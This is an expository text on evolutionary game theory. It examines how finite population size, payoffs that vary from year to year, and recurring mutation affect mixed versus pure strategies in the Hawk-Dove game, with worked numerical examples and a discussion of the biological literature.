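| Type | Hawks it can meet | Doves it can meet | Mixed strategists it can meet | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 3 | 4 | 2 | (−3 + 8 + 1)/9 = 0.667 |
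| Dove | 4 | 3 | 2 | (0 + 3 + 1)/9 = 0.444 |
| Mixed strategist | 4 | 4 | 1 | (−2 + 6 + 0.5)/9 = 0.500 |

Hawks and doves together average 0.556, which is 0.056 more than the mixed strategists earn.

The gap depends on how each animal would do against a copy of itself, because an animal never plays itself. A hawk gains by missing a fight worth −1, and a dove loses by missing a peaceful division worth 1. On average the pure types miss a contest worth 0, while a mixed strategist misses one worth 1/2.

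A general formula shows that this happens in every population, not only at equilibrium. Let N be the number of animals, and let S be the sum of their probabilities of playing hawk. An animal that plays hawk with probability q earns

[N − 1 − S + q(N − 2S) + 2q²] / (N − 1).

In the replicator equation, the payoff is linear in q. In a finite population, the term 2q² makes it curve upwards, so a pure hawk and a pure dove together earn more than two animals that each play hawk half the time. A mixed strategist earns 2q(1 − q)/(N − 1) less than the average for hawks and doves in the proportions q to 1 − q. For q = 1/2 the shortfall is 1/(2(N − 1)), whatever the rest of the population does. This is 0.056 among ten animals and 0.0005 among a thousand.

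Many models of finite populations include this effect. In the payoff formulas of *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, for example, a player whose type has i members has only i − 1 opponents of its own type. Nunn and colleagues use the replicator equation's payoffs instead, so their fixation probabilities leave the effect out.

N has to include every animal that might have been an opponent. Suppose a million animals split at random into groups of ten and fight only within their groups. The other nine animals in a hawk's group are then a random sample of the other 999,999, so the effect is as weak as in an undivided population of a million.

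### Would anyone gain by switching?

With five hawks and five doves, a hawk meets four hawks and five doves and earns 0.667. If it became a dove, it would meet the same nine animals and earn 0.556. A dove meets five hawks and four doves and earns 0.444, but would earn 0.333 as a hawk. Every animal would therefore lose by switching, even though hawks earn more than doves. A dove that became a hawk wouldn't earn 0.667, because it would face five other hawks instead of four.

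Bernergård and Wärneryd used a switching test of this kind to examine Nash's idea that a mixed strategy can describe the average play of a population. They pointed out that no individual in a finite population faces exactly that average, because the average includes its own action. They called an equilibrium "non-artifactual" if no player would gain by switching when each player's own action is slightly rarer among its opponents than in the population. The difference can be arbitrarily small, which avoids the problem that an equilibrium may require a fractional number of players, such as six and two-thirds hawks.

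Some equilibria exist only in infinite populations. Suppose ten drivers choose between left and right, and a driver earns 1 for meeting another on the same side and 0 otherwise. If five choose each side, a driver on the left meets four others on the left and earns 4/9 on average, but would earn 5/9 by moving to the right. The same incentive to switch exists in every finite population, however large, so the even split is an equilibrium only when the population is infinite.

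A mix that uses every action passes the test exactly when each action is a worst reply to itself. Hawk meets this condition because it earns −1 against a hawk, where dove would earn 0, and dove meets it because it earns 1 against a dove, where hawk would earn 2. Bernergård and Wärneryd proved that in games with two actions, a mix of both passes exactly when it is neutrally stable. Neutral stability is a weaker condition than being an ESS because it allows mutants to tie with the residents, though not to beat them.

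With three actions, neither condition implies the other. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, the even mix is neutrally stable. But if nine players divide evenly, a rock player earns 1 and would earn 1.125 by switching to scissors, since only two other players would still be playing rock. In another of their examples, each action is a worst reply to itself, so no player in an evenly divided population gains by switching. The even mix is not neutrally stable, however, because a mutant that divides its play between two of the three actions earns 3 against itself, while the residents earn 8/3 against it.

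The switching test suits players who choose their actions. Natural selection compares the payoffs of different animals, and by that comparison five hawks and five doves are not at rest. The hawks have more offspring, and their number rises until there are six hawks and four doves, when both types earn 0.333. In general, the two types earn the same when the number of hawks is

1 + N · V/C,

or one more than the infinite-population theory predicts. Any of the six hawks could now raise its payoff to 0.444 by becoming a dove. Doing so would raise the remaining hawks' payoff to 0.667, so the animal that switched would fall behind them. People who each choose their own best action would therefore stop at five hawks, while people who copy whoever earns more would go on to six.

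Mixed strategists do no better at this new resting point. With five hawks, three doves and two mixed strategists, hawks and doves each earn 0.333 and mixed strategists earn 0.278. The formula above implies that when hawks and doves earn the same, every kind of mixed strategist earns less than they do, including one that plays hawk six times in ten.

### How to cheat against a mixed ESS

Biologists and economists argued about these effects for about a decade. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, traces the argument to Riley in 1979 and Vickery in 1987 ("How to cheat against a simple mixed strategy ESS"), who showed that mutants can invade a finite population whose members all play an ESS as Maynard Smith defined it.

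In the Hawk-Dove game, the cheat is a pure hawk. Suppose one joins nine mixed strategists who each play hawk half the time. The hawk meets only mixed strategists and earns 0.5, while each mixed strategist meets eight other mixed strategists and the hawk, and earns 0.389. The hawk does better because there are no other hawks for it to meet. Under the ordinary ESS conditions it should fail, because it does so badly against other hawks.

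A lone dove has the opposite problem. It also earns 0.5, but its presence raises the mixed strategists' payoff to 0.611.

The hawks' advantage ends when there are three of them. Neill derives a formula for the number of mutants at which both types earn the same, and for pure hawks among these mixed strategists it gives three whatever the size of the population. A mutant that plays hawk with some other probability q above one half breaks even at

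(q + 1/2)/(q − 1/2)

animals. That is 11 for q = 0.6 and 101 for q = 0.51, if the population is large enough to hold them. Milder mutants can become more numerous because each adds less to the overall amount of fighting.

Even in a large population, three hawks change how well the next mutant does. If a dove appears, it earns exactly as much as the hawks do, and both earn 1/(2(N − 1)) more than the mixed strategists. From then on, selection keeps the number of hawks two above the number of doves as both increase and replace the mixed strategists. Without random events, only hawks and doves would be left.

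Neill gives a more extreme example, in which two mutant strategies can each survive in small numbers among the residents and earn 1,000 whenever they meet each other. Once a few mutants of one kind are present, the arrival of the other kind destroys the resident population.

Maynard Smith argued in 1988, in answer to Vickery, that finite populations tend to evolve the mixed ESS. Vickery published a reply in the same journal that year. Riley and Vickery correctly object that a lone hawk earns more than the mixed strategists around it, but this doesn't establish which type will win, because a small population also changes by chance.

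The objection also does not disappear in a large population. Fudenberg and Levine wrote in a 1998 textbook that for a reasonably large population it should not matter whether players can meet themselves. Neill disagreed, and proposed a "large population ESS", a strategy that beats any given number of mutants once the population is large enough. If a mutant does as well against the residents as they do against each other, two further conditions must hold:

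- the residents do at least as well against the mutant as it does against itself;
- the residents do better against the mutant than it does against them.

The half-and-half mixed strategist fails the last condition because it earns −1/2 against a hawk, while the hawk earns 1/2. Any other strategy would lose to a hawk or a dove in a very large population, so the Hawk-Dove game has no large population ESS. Neill still considered it reasonable to treat a large population as infinite in this game, because the finite-population solution approaches p* as the population grows.

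His analysis assumes that chance has little effect compared with selection, which is doubtful when there are only a few mutants. In a population of 1,000 with β = 0.1, a lone hawk's growth advantage over the mixed strategists is 0.0001 per generation. In the Wright–Fisher process, it has about a 37 per cent chance of leaving no offspring. Most such hawks would disappear long before a dove appeared.

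### Schaffer's finite-population ESS

If hawks can invade a population that plays hawk half the time, perhaps the residents should play hawk more often. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition of an ESS to take account of population size. A single mutant must earn no more than the residents earn in its presence. For the Hawk-Dove game, this condition gives the probability of playing hawk as

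(V/C) · N/(N − 2).

With these payoffs, the formula gives 1 or more in a population of four or fewer, so the animals always play hawk. The table shows some larger populations.

| Population size | Probability of playing hawk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.833 | −0.389 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.219 |
| 20 | 0.556 | 0.383 |
| 100 | 0.510 | 0.479 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.498 |

Animals in small populations fight more than is good for them, because harming every rival slightly can be as useful as helping oneself. In a population of ten, a mutant dove would earn 0.375, while the residents earn 0.219 without it. But the dove does not spread, because by not fighting it raises the residents' payoff to 0.375 as well. A mutant hawk lowers its own payoff to 0.125, and the damage it does lowers the residents' payoff to the same level.

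Schaffer called this behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it becomes stronger as the population shrinks. It requires no hostile motive, because in a population of fixed size an animal's descendants increase their share if it earns more or if the others earn less. In a large population, one animal has too little effect on the average payoff to gain much by lowering it.

Small populations of mixed and pure strategists behave differently. Ten mixed strategists at Schaffer's ESS play hawk 62.5 per cent of the time, whereas ten pure strategists settle at 60 per cent hawks.

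Schaffer proved that the mixed ESS resists invasion by any one type of mutant, however many there are. With M mutants who play hawk with probability q, the mutants earn

2(M − 1)(q − p_N)²/(N − 1)

less than the residents, where p_N is the residents' probability. A single mutant ties, and two or more do worse. The three-hawk foothold has gone.

Schaffer also worked out when two mutant types arriving together can begin to invade. In this game, with one mutant of each type, both earn more than the residents exactly when one plays hawk more often than the residents and the other less often. If a hawk and a dove join eight residents who play hawk with probability 0.625, each newcomer earns 0.333 and each resident 0.281. The dove's presence now helps the hawk more than it helps the residents.

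Hawks and doves that arrive in equal numbers have an advantage over the mixed strategists in a finite population, but only tie with them in an infinite one.

### Invading is not taking over

A mutant that can increase when rare may still have little chance of replacing the rest of the population. Lessard's 2005 work on ESS theory therefore based long-term stability in finite populations on fixation probabilities.

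The calculation is easiest under weak selection, when payoffs only slightly affect reproduction. Chance then largely determines how long the population spends with each number of mutants. In the Moran process, whether a single mutant is more likely than a neutral one to take over the population depends on the mutants' payoff advantage at each number of mutants from 1 to N − 1, weighted by the number of residents left. Early advantages therefore count for more, but a brief one may not be enough.

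Pure hawks have a positive payoff lead over half-and-half mixed strategists when there are one or two hawks, no lead when there are three, and a negative lead when there are more. In a population of eight, the weighted leads add up to zero. A single hawk's chance of taking over is better than neutral in smaller populations and worse in larger ones.

Less extreme mutants do better. Under weak selection, a mutant has a better than neutral chance of replacing the half-and-half mixed strategists if it plays hawk with a probability between

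1/2 and 1/2 + 3/(N − 2).

This range extends to 0.875 with ten animals but only to 0.531 with 100. In a large population, cheats can therefore take over only if they are very similar to the residents.

Schaffer's ESS also rules this out. Mutants of a single type never earn more than the residents, however many there are, and they earn less when there are two or more. Every mutant's fixation probability is therefore below 1/N, under strong selection as well as weak.

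As the population grows, the calculation approaches a result that *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies* (Tarnita, Antal and Nowak, 2009) applies to individuals who mix. Under weak selection, a mutant is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over if it would earn more than the residents when it made up one third of the population. In the Hawk-Dove game, no mutant meets this condition against residents who play p*, because at that share it has made the action it favours too common. Tarnita and colleagues found that if new strategies appear very rarely, p* is the most abundant strategy in the long run. Their formulas are for large populations, where self-exclusion has no noticeable effect on a contest between two types.

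These results support Maynard Smith more than Vickery, but they concern one mutant type at a time. They don't show what happens when mixed strategists already share the population with both hawks and doves. There, self-exclusion always favours the pure types, which works against the 1/(2N) lead that sampling noise gives mixed strategists.

### Which effect is stronger?

Orzack and colleagues concluded that finite population size has some effects that favour a population in which everyone plays the ESS and others that work against it. Both kinds of effect weaken in the same proportion as the population grows, so neither can be said to predominate.

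When selection is gradual, the effects of self-exclusion and sampling noise can be compared. The payoff shortfall of 1/(2(N − 1)) reduces growth per generation by β times that amount. With V = 2, C = 4 and β = 0.1, rare mixed strategists lose about a tenth as much growth from self-exclusion as they gain from sampling noise. In a population of 1,000, they lose 0.00005 per generation and gain 0.0005.

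When mixed strategists are common, self-exclusion matters even less. Its effect relative to the pure strategists stays the same, while the lead from sampling noise grows as the pure strategists become fewer. With both effects included, twice the average change in the mixed strategists' share m, divided by the variance of that change, is approximately

1/(1 − m) − β.

The first term comes from sampling and the second from self-exclusion. When β is 0.1 and mixed strategists start as a third of the population, self-exclusion lowers their chance of taking over from 0.556 to about 0.546. A single mixed strategist's chance falls from 2/N to about 1.93/N. Population size does not appear in the formula, so the balance between the two effects is the same for a thousand animals as for a million.

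Sampling noise is therefore the stronger effect under gradual selection, although both effects depend on population size in the same way. The balance shifts towards pure strategists as selection becomes stronger, because self-exclusion acts through payoffs and the disadvantage it creates grows with β. The approximation is unreliable for strong selection, because the terms it omits may be as large as self-exclusion and a small population may lose a type before average play settles near equilibrium.

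Orzack and colleagues used simulations because neither effect is always stronger. Their lower estimates of how often the ESS evolves are consistent with self-exclusion, which earlier arguments for mixed strategists had neglected. But self-exclusion is probably not the whole explanation, because the starting mix of strategies also affected the outcome.

The type of competition mattered as well, and the sex-ratio game suggests one reason. If all the young in a population mate at random, siblings included, every mother's offspring face the same ratio of males to females, because her own brood counts towards it just as every other brood does. Her score is therefore linear in her own proportion of sons, without the upward curve that would favour mothers who produce only one sex. In pairwise contests like the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, self-exclusion penalises mixing because animals of different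 types face different sets of opponents.

Fisher and Wright, two founders of population genetics, disagreed about the importance of chance, but both assumed a single kind of relationship between population size and the intensity of selection. Orzack and colleagues concluded that, in these games, selection on strategies can become stronger as the population shrinks. The payoff shortfall of mixed strategists is about a hundred times as large among ten animals as among a thousand. Chance becomes stronger at nearly the same rate, so shrinking the population does not by itself cause pure strategists to win.

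## What if payoffs vary from year to year, or are not linear?

So far, payoffs have stayed the same from year to year. In nature, food may be plentiful one year and scarce the next, and a behaviour that succeeds in the first may fail in the second. In Imhof's model, mixed strategists had an advantage only if their growth was steadier than that of the pure types. Variable payoffs can give mixed strategists this steadier growth, even when animals are not playing a game against each other.

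### Good years and bad years

Suppose an animal can behave in one of two ways, A or B, and years are of two kinds, A-years and B-years, which are equally common and impossible to predict. In an A-year, an animal that does A leaves 1.5 offspring and one that does B leaves 0.5. In a B-year, these numbers are reversed. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith also began their comparison of pure and mixed strategists with a simple model of fluctuating selection.

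Pure A and pure B animals each leave one offspring on average over the two kinds of year, but both lineages shrink because numbers multiply from year to year. One A-year and one B-year together multiply a lineage of pure A animals by 1.5 · 0.5 = 0.75, or √0.75 ≈ 0.866 per year. After ten years of each kind, 1,000 animals have become 56. Pure B animals decline at the same rate. If a genotype makes its carriers do A or B with equal probability, and there are many carriers, about half do each. They then leave (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 offspring on average in either kind of year, so 1,000 of them still number about 1,000 after the same 20 years.

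The long-run growth of a lineage therefore depends on its geometric mean fitness. This is found by multiplying its average numbers of offspring over n years and taking the nth root. In logarithms, Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, write the growth rate of a genotype as

r = Σ_k P_k log(Σ_i g_i f_ik),

where P_k is the probability of a year of kind k, g_i is the share of carriers that develop behaviour i, and f_ik is the number of offspring that behaviour i leaves in such a year. The inner sum averages over the carriers alive in one year, and the outer sum averages over years. The genotype with the highest r wins in almost every long sequence of years.

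This is bet-hedging, which may also explain why fruit flies vary in their temperature preferences. Cooper and Kaplan described it in 1982 as adaptive coin-flipping. In *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, Cooper (2013) later pointed out that it closely resembles investment mathematically. An investor who puts everything into one share that gains or loses half its value each year will almost certainly be ruined. Splitting the money evenly between two shares that move in opposite directions prevents this, as long as the investor restores the even split every year.

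A population of half pure A and half pure B animals is like a portfolio that nobody rebalances. After one A-year, 75 per cent of the animals are A. If a B-year follows, the population returns to an even split, but at three-quarters of its original size. If a second A-year follows, 90 per cent are A. The ratio of A to B triples or falls to a third each year, and nothing in the model pushes it back. In a population of 1,000, one type usually disappears within a few decades. The coin-flipping genotype does rebalance, because the offspring of both A and B animals are equally likely to be A or B.

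### How a genotype gains when its carriers do not

Every animal in this example expects one offspring, whichever behaviour it uses. *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* accordingly classes the geometric mean principle as a principle about what a population maximises, not an individual. The advantage does appear in a single generation, however, if we measure each animal's contribution as a share of that generation. Suppose that 75 per cent of the animals are A and 25 per cent are B, with a few coin-flippers among them. The population averages 1.25 offspring per animal in an A-year and 0.75 in a B-year. Dividing each type's offspring by these averages gives:

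| Type | A-year | B-year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure A | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Pure B | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

The coin-flippers always leave one offspring each, but that offspring makes up a larger share of the new generation when the common type has a bad year. Like mixed strategists in the Hawk-Dove game, they do better than the average whichever pure type is more common. If A and B are equal in number, the coin-flippers gain nothing that year, but one type then becomes more common, so they gain in the next.

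Bet-hedging has an advantage when animals inherit their behaviour, but not when they copy others at a rate proportional to the others' current payoff. *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2014) analyses this kind of copying. Changes in a type's share depend on the difference between its payoff and the average, without dividing by the average. In the example, coin-flippers earn 0.25 less than the average in an A-year and 0.25 more in a B-year, so their expected share stays the same. The paper shows that when expected payoffs are equal, a strategy's chance of surviving is its initial share, however variable its payoff.

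### Why carriers must toss separate coins

The coin-flipping genotype is protected from year-to-year variation only because some of its carriers do A while others do B. Suppose they all followed a single coin toss each year, perhaps in response to the same irrelevant cue. Each carrier would still do A half the time, but the lineage would leave either 1.5 or 0.5 offspring per animal in any given year. Its long-run growth factor would then be 0.866 per year, the same as for a pure type.

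Separate tosses give little protection if there are few carriers. A single carrier that tosses a coin at birth takes the same risk as a pure strategist. With ten carriers, uneven splits are still common, and long-run growth is about 0.987. Even a very large lineage grows about as slowly as one with ten independent carriers if its carriers' choices are slightly correlated, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two.

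A mixed strategist that switches during its own life can spread its risk without other carriers of the strategy. If the year offers many separate occasions to breed or feed, and the results add up, an animal that does A on half of them leaves one offspring in either kind of year. Randomising on each occasion and randomising once at birth were equivalent when payoffs were fixed and carriers were numerous, but randomising on each occasion is safer when years vary and carriers are few.

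All this applies to variation that affects the whole population at once. If each animal instead has its own patch of habitat, and half the patches favour A each year, a large lineage of pure A animals leaves one offspring per animal every year and does not benefit from hedging. Mertikopoulos and Viossat make the same distinction, using squirrels as an example. A squirrel that stores many nuts is more likely to survive a long winter, but exposes itself to predators while gathering them. The winter is equally long for every squirrel, so storing many nuts does well throughout the population and storing few does badly, or the other way round.

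### How much hedging pays

An even split is best only if the two kinds of year are equally common. Suppose that A-years occur with probability P. Maximising r gives the best proportion of carriers doing A as

g = 2P − 1/2.

If 60 per cent of years are A-years, 70 per cent of the carriers should do A. If at least 75 per cent of years are A-years, all the carriers should do A, and hedging no longer helps.

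Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain such results by treating each behaviour as an investment in different kinds of year. One hypothetical specialist leaves two offspring in an A-year and none in a B-year, and another does the reverse. Pure A is equivalent to three-quarters of the first and one-quarter of the second, so three-quarters of its investment is in A-years. For pure B, the share is one-quarter. The best genotype invests in each kind of year in proportion to how often that kind of year occurs, so a mix of A and B can match any frequency of A-years from 25 to 75 per cent. Within that range, the best proportion of A rises linearly with the frequency of A-years. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues predict a linear relationship of this kind whatever the shape of the trade-off.

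Bet-hedgers also compete with generalists, animals of a single type that do reasonably well in every year. In the example, an intermediate behaviour that left 1.1 offspring in both kinds of year would outgrow the coin-flippers, while one that left 0.9 would not. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues illustrate this with frogs that breed in temporary ponds. Tadpoles that stay in the water longer become larger and fitter frogs, but die if the pond dries up first. In their model, a mixture of tadpoles that leave the water at 34 and 48 days does better than any single age if the best single age is between those two. If the best single age is between 32 and 34 days, no mixture improves on it.

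### Hawks and doves with a changing reward

In *Surprising Evolutionary Predictions from Enhanced Ecological Realism*, Dieckmann and Metz (2006) added changing conditions to the Hawk-Dove game. They call the neutrality of mixed strategies a "degeneracy", meaning it depends on an exact coincidence in the equations. To test this neutrality, they calculated invasion fitness, the long-run growth rate of a rare newcomer in a population that has settled down.

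Suppose that residents play hawk with probability p and a newcomer does so with probability q. Before crowding reduces everyone's offspring by the same factor, the newcomer leaves

W(q, p) = R + (r/2)[V(1 + q − p) − Cpq].

Here R is the number of offspring an animal would have without contests, and r is the number of contests per generation. Crowding holds the resident population constant, so the invasion fitness is log[W(q, p)/W(p, p)]. This has the same sign as (q − p)(V − pC), so even with population growth and crowding, every newcomer is neutral at p = V/C, as in the ordinary game.

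Dieckmann and Metz then let the reward alternate at random between a rich-year value of (1 + c)V and a poor-year value of V/(1 + c), each with probability one half. With subscripts for the two kinds of year, the invasion fitness becomes

½ log[W₁(q, p)/W₁(p, p)] + ½ log[W₂(q, p)/W₂(p, p)].

For any c above zero, the many neutral mixtures disappear and selection leads to a single outcome, in which every animal plays the same mixed strategy.

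To see why, take V = 2 and C = 4 with c = 1, so that the reward is 4 in rich years and 1 in poor ones. Let R be 2 and r be 1. The population then settles where everyone plays hawk with probability 0.521. Offspring numbers before crowding are:

| Type | Rich year | Poor year | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare hawk | 3.92 | 1.70 | 2.578 |
| Rare dove | 2.96 | 2.24 | 2.574 |
| Resident | 3.46 | 1.96 | 2.601 |

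Hawks do better in rich years and doves in poor ones. The residents spread their risk by playing both actions, so each pure type grows about 1 per cent more slowly per generation than the residents do.

Rare mixed strategists can invade a population of pure hawks and doves. If the two pure types coexist, each has a long-run growth rate of zero. In any year, a mixed strategist's expected number of offspring is a weighted average of a hawk's and a dove's. The logarithm of a weighted average is greater than the weighted average of the logarithms whenever the two numbers differ, so the mixed strategist's long-run growth rate is positive. This holds for any mix of the two actions, but only one mix can resist invasion by all the others.

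The difference between the populations again depends on the reward varying from year to year. If it instead varied randomly from contest to contest within each year, only its average of 2.5 would matter. The equilibrium mix would be 2.5/4 = 0.625, and populations of pure and mixed strategists would be equivalent.

### When mixing costs contests

In another variation, Dieckmann and Metz kept the reward fixed but let the number of contests depend on the animal's strategy. Hawks might seek out contests and doves avoid them, or the reverse. Dieckmann and Metz assumed that both animals influence whether they meet, so the rate of contests between two animals is the geometric mean of their individual rates.

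Suppose a pure hawk's individual rate is 20 per cent above that of an even mixer, a pure dove's is 20 per cent below, and the rate rises linearly with the probability of playing hawk. The equilibrium moves, but the population still settles at a mixed strategy, which plays hawk with probability about 0.54 and which neither pure type can invade.

The opposite can happen if animals that always behave in the same way get through more contests, perhaps because switching between actions wastes time. Let an animal that plays hawk with probability q have the rate

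1 + k(q − 1/2)².

With k = 1, pure hawks and pure doves have a rate of 1.25 and even mixers a rate of 1. In a population of even mixers, each contest is worth 1/2 on average to any newcomer. A pure newcomer has √1.25 = 1.118 times as many contests as a resident, so it earns 0.559 compared with the resident's 0.5, and both hawks and doves can invade. In a population of half hawks and half doves, hawks and doves each earn 0.625, while a rare even mixer earns only 0.559. If k = −1, a pure newcomer among even mixers earns 0.433, and the mixed strategy is an ESS.

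For values of k between 0 and 4, selection first moves the population in small steps towards playing hawk half the time, because playing hawk slightly too often or too rarely is a disadvantage. Once the population is there, more hawkish and more dovish newcomers both do better than the residents. Biologists call this an evolutionary branching point, because a population of one type may split there into two that grow more and more different. With these numbers, the branches would end as pure hawks and pure doves, but Dieckmann and Metz note that in other cases they may be mixed strategies.

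These outcomes can be compared on a chart of which newcomers can invade which residents, with the resident's probability of playing hawk on the horizontal axis and the newcomer's on the vertical axis. In the ordinary game, the chart has a vertical line at p*, along which every newcomer is neutral. A small change in the model tilts or bends this line. Depending on the direction of the tilt, residents at equilibrium either resist all nearby newcomers or can be invaded from both sides. The ordinary Hawk-Dove game therefore lies exactly on the boundary between an ESS and a branching point.

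### Contests that take time

The instability that waiting times can cause in games with three actions cannot occur with two. Theorists have proved that with two actions, pure strategists return to equilibrium after a small disturbance exactly when the matching mixed strategy is an ESS. Their methods work only for two actions, and before anyone had found an example, they conjectured that the result would fail with three.

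The two populations still differ in composition. Suppose that an animal takes one unit of time on average to find another, and that after two hawks fight, each must wait 1.75 units before searching again. Other contests involve no wait, and a waiting animal cannot take part in a contest. With V = 2 and C = 4, the ESS is to play hawk with probability 1/3.

In the matching population of pure strategists, however, 3/7 of the animals are hawks. At any moment a third of the hawks are recovering from fights, so hawks make up only 1/3 of the animals available for a contest. Counting all the animals would therefore overestimate how often a searching animal meets a hawk. An animal that randomises at each contest should play hawk with probability 1/3, whereas a genotype that fixes each carrier's behaviour at birth should produce hawks with probability 3/7.

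Pure and mixed strategists can still coexist in any proportion, even though fitness is no longer linear in an animal's own probabilities. At equilibrium, hawks and doves earn the same payoff per unit of time. If an animal divides its contests between the two actions, its total payoff and total time are both weighted averages of theirs, so it earns the same payoff per unit of time as they do. Exact linearity is therefore sufficient for a line of equilibria but not necessary. It is enough that whenever the pure actions do equally well, every mixture of them does equally well too.

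With three actions, the proportion of mixed strategists can determine whether the population is stable. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, only one action involves waiting, and a population of pure strategists moves away from equilibrium. Adding individuals that play all three actions equally often leaves average play at equilibrium, but that equilibrium is stable only if they make up more than about 66 per cent of the population.

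The instability also depends on how the model treats waiting animals. In a modified replicator equation, only animals that are not waiting can interact and gain resources. With this change, a population state that corresponds to an ESS is stable for any number of actions.

### What remains if payoffs are only nearly linear?

Dieckmann and Metz suggest that only the features of a game that survive small changes to the model are likely to be biologically relevant. The prediction of average play does well by that standard. When the reward alternates between 2.2 and about 1.8 (c = 0.1), the probability of playing hawk rises only from 0.5 to 0.5005. Even when the reward alternates between 4 and 1, the probability rises only to 0.521. The prediction that pure and mixed strategists are equivalent does not survive, because arbitrarily small changes can favour either type.

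But a small change may take a very long time to have an effect. With c = 0.1, mixed strategists gain about 0.02 per cent per generation on a population of hawks and doves, so they need several thousand generations to change its composition much. In a population of about 2,800, this gain is no larger than the lead of 1/(2N) they already have from random sampling. The lead from sampling shrinks in larger populations while the gain from changing rewards stays the same, so changing rewards become the main reason mixed strategists spread. The neutral line is a good description over shorter periods, and Dieckmann and Metz themselves warn against treating the simple models as useless.

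Several small departures may also act at once and favour different outcomes. Suppose that randomising reduces a mixed strategist's payoff by 0.01 per contest. In the example with R = 2 and r = 1, this lowers its growth by about 0.4 per cent per generation, roughly twenty times what it gains from rewards that vary by c = 0.1. The rewards would have to alternate between about 3.1 and 1.3 to offset this loss. A biologist could predict how often the animals fight from the average payoffs alone, but predicting which population evolves would also require measuring the loss from randomising and the variation between years.

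## What happens when new strategies keep arising?

So far, each population has started with a fixed set of types. Over longer periods, mutation adds new types, and a mutant may play hawk with any probability from 0 to 1. If it succeeds, later mutants compete with it. Whether a population ends up with one mixed type or several types depends on how long types can coexist compared with the time between mutations.

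### Which types can last together?

Let p* be one half, and suppose that two types play hawk with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. Both probabilities are below p*, so hawk is the better action whatever the types' shares, and the 0.4 type always has the higher payoff. If the strength of selection, β, is 0.1 and we ignore chance, the 0.4 type takes about 2,900 generations to spread from one animal to all but one in a population of 10,000, and about 4,400 in a population of a million.

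If the types instead play hawk with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, each earns more than the other when it is rare, so selection keeps their shares close to equal. Chance could still eliminate one, but among 10,000 animals this would take roughly 10⁷⁸ generations.

Nunn and colleagues state as a general rule that two types on the same side of p* coexist for a time proportional to the population size, N (which they call K), and that two types on opposite sides coexist for a time exponential in N. The time for types on the same side is best read as an upper limit, because Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, found that when one type always does better, a successful takeover lasts a number of generations proportional only to the logarithm of N. The takeover time grows as √N if one type plays exactly p*, and in proportion to N if the two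 types are neutral.

Models of long-run evolution often assume that one type takes over before the next mutant appears. Adaptive dynamics, which follows a trait through a long series of mutations, usually does too. The assumption fails for types on opposite sides of p* unless mutation is extremely rare. According to *How small are small mutation rates?* (2011), it is a good approximation in a game like Hawk-Dove only if the mutation rate is below e^(−N)/√N, where N is the population size. For 100 animals, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ per birth. In all other two-action games, a rate below 1/(N ln N) is enough, which is about 0.002 for the same population.

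Assuming that mutations are rare also affects a model's results. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) notes that when mutations are rare enough, its populations spend almost all their time with everyone playing the same pure strategy, so mixtures of different pure strategists are "essentially never observed". Such a model can't be used to test whether a mixed population would last if mutations were more frequent.

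### At most three types at a time

Champagnat and Méléard (2008), in *Polymorphic evolution sequence and evolutionary branching*, developed a version of adaptive dynamics in which several types can coexist. Mutants must arrive slowly enough for the population to settle between arrivals, which takes time proportional to the logarithm of the population's size, but soon enough that chance doesn't first eliminate one of the coexisting types. Each mutant then invades with a probability proportional to its growth rate when rare.

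In the Hawk-Dove game, that growth rate is zero once types on both sides of p* have reached equilibrium, because average play is p* and every strategy earns the same. Champagnat and Méléard's formula would then predict no further change. Nunn and colleagues instead include random drift along the line of equilibria, which eliminates either the mutant or the resident on the same side of p* after a time proportional to N. The remaining two types persist until the next mutant arrives.

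The population therefore rarely has more than three types if the time between mutants is much longer than N generations but much shorter than the exponential time. In a large population, this requires mutation to be very rare. With 10,000 animals, it means that fewer than one birth in 100 million produces a new strategy, and with a million animals, fewer than one in a trillion. If mutation is more frequent, new types arise before drift has eliminated earlier ones.

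When the condition holds, a researcher can simulate evolution one mutant at a time. The fixation formula gives each mutant's chance of replacing a resident, so the researcher does not need to simulate every birth and death.

### When every type is on the same side of p*

Nunn and colleagues examine two cases. In the first, no animal ever plays hawk more often than p*. The resident type's frequency of playing hawk is d below p*, and a mutant's is closer to p* by a small amount s. The mutant always earns more than the resident. The strength of selection relative to chance is proportional to N · s · d, where N is the population size, so selection is more effective in larger populations.

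Over many small mutations, the resident type fluctuates randomly around p*. Selection pulls it towards p* with a strength proportional to N times its distance from p*, but worse mutants sometimes take over by chance, so its typical distance from p* is of order 1/√N. *Adaptive dynamics in logistic branching populations* (2007) derives a more general equation for this kind of process, in which the most common trait in a finite population changes through both selection and random drift.

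With V = 2 and C = 4, the long-run result has a simple form. Suppose that one type always takes over before the next appears, and that a mutation from any strategy to another is as likely as the reverse. In the Wright–Fisher process, the share of time that the residents spend playing hawk with probability q is then proportional to

e^(−2βN(q − p*)²).

With β = 0.1, the typical distance from p* is 5 percentage points among 1,000 animals and half a percentage point among 100,000.

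Nunn and colleagues do not let mutants cross p* in this case, but the restriction matters little once the residents are close to p*. Two types on opposite sides of p* coexist for a time that grows roughly as e^(2βNd²), where d is now the distance from p* to the nearer type. At the typical distance the exponent is only 1/2, so selection does little to keep both types in the population.

### When hawks are already established

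In the second case, the population already includes pure hawks, and the evolving type again plays hawk less often than p*. The hawks' share adjusts until average play is p*, so a mutant nearer to p* earns no more than the type it came from. Its only advantage comes from sampling errors in average play, and as with exact equilibrium mixers, a larger population does not make this advantage more decisive.

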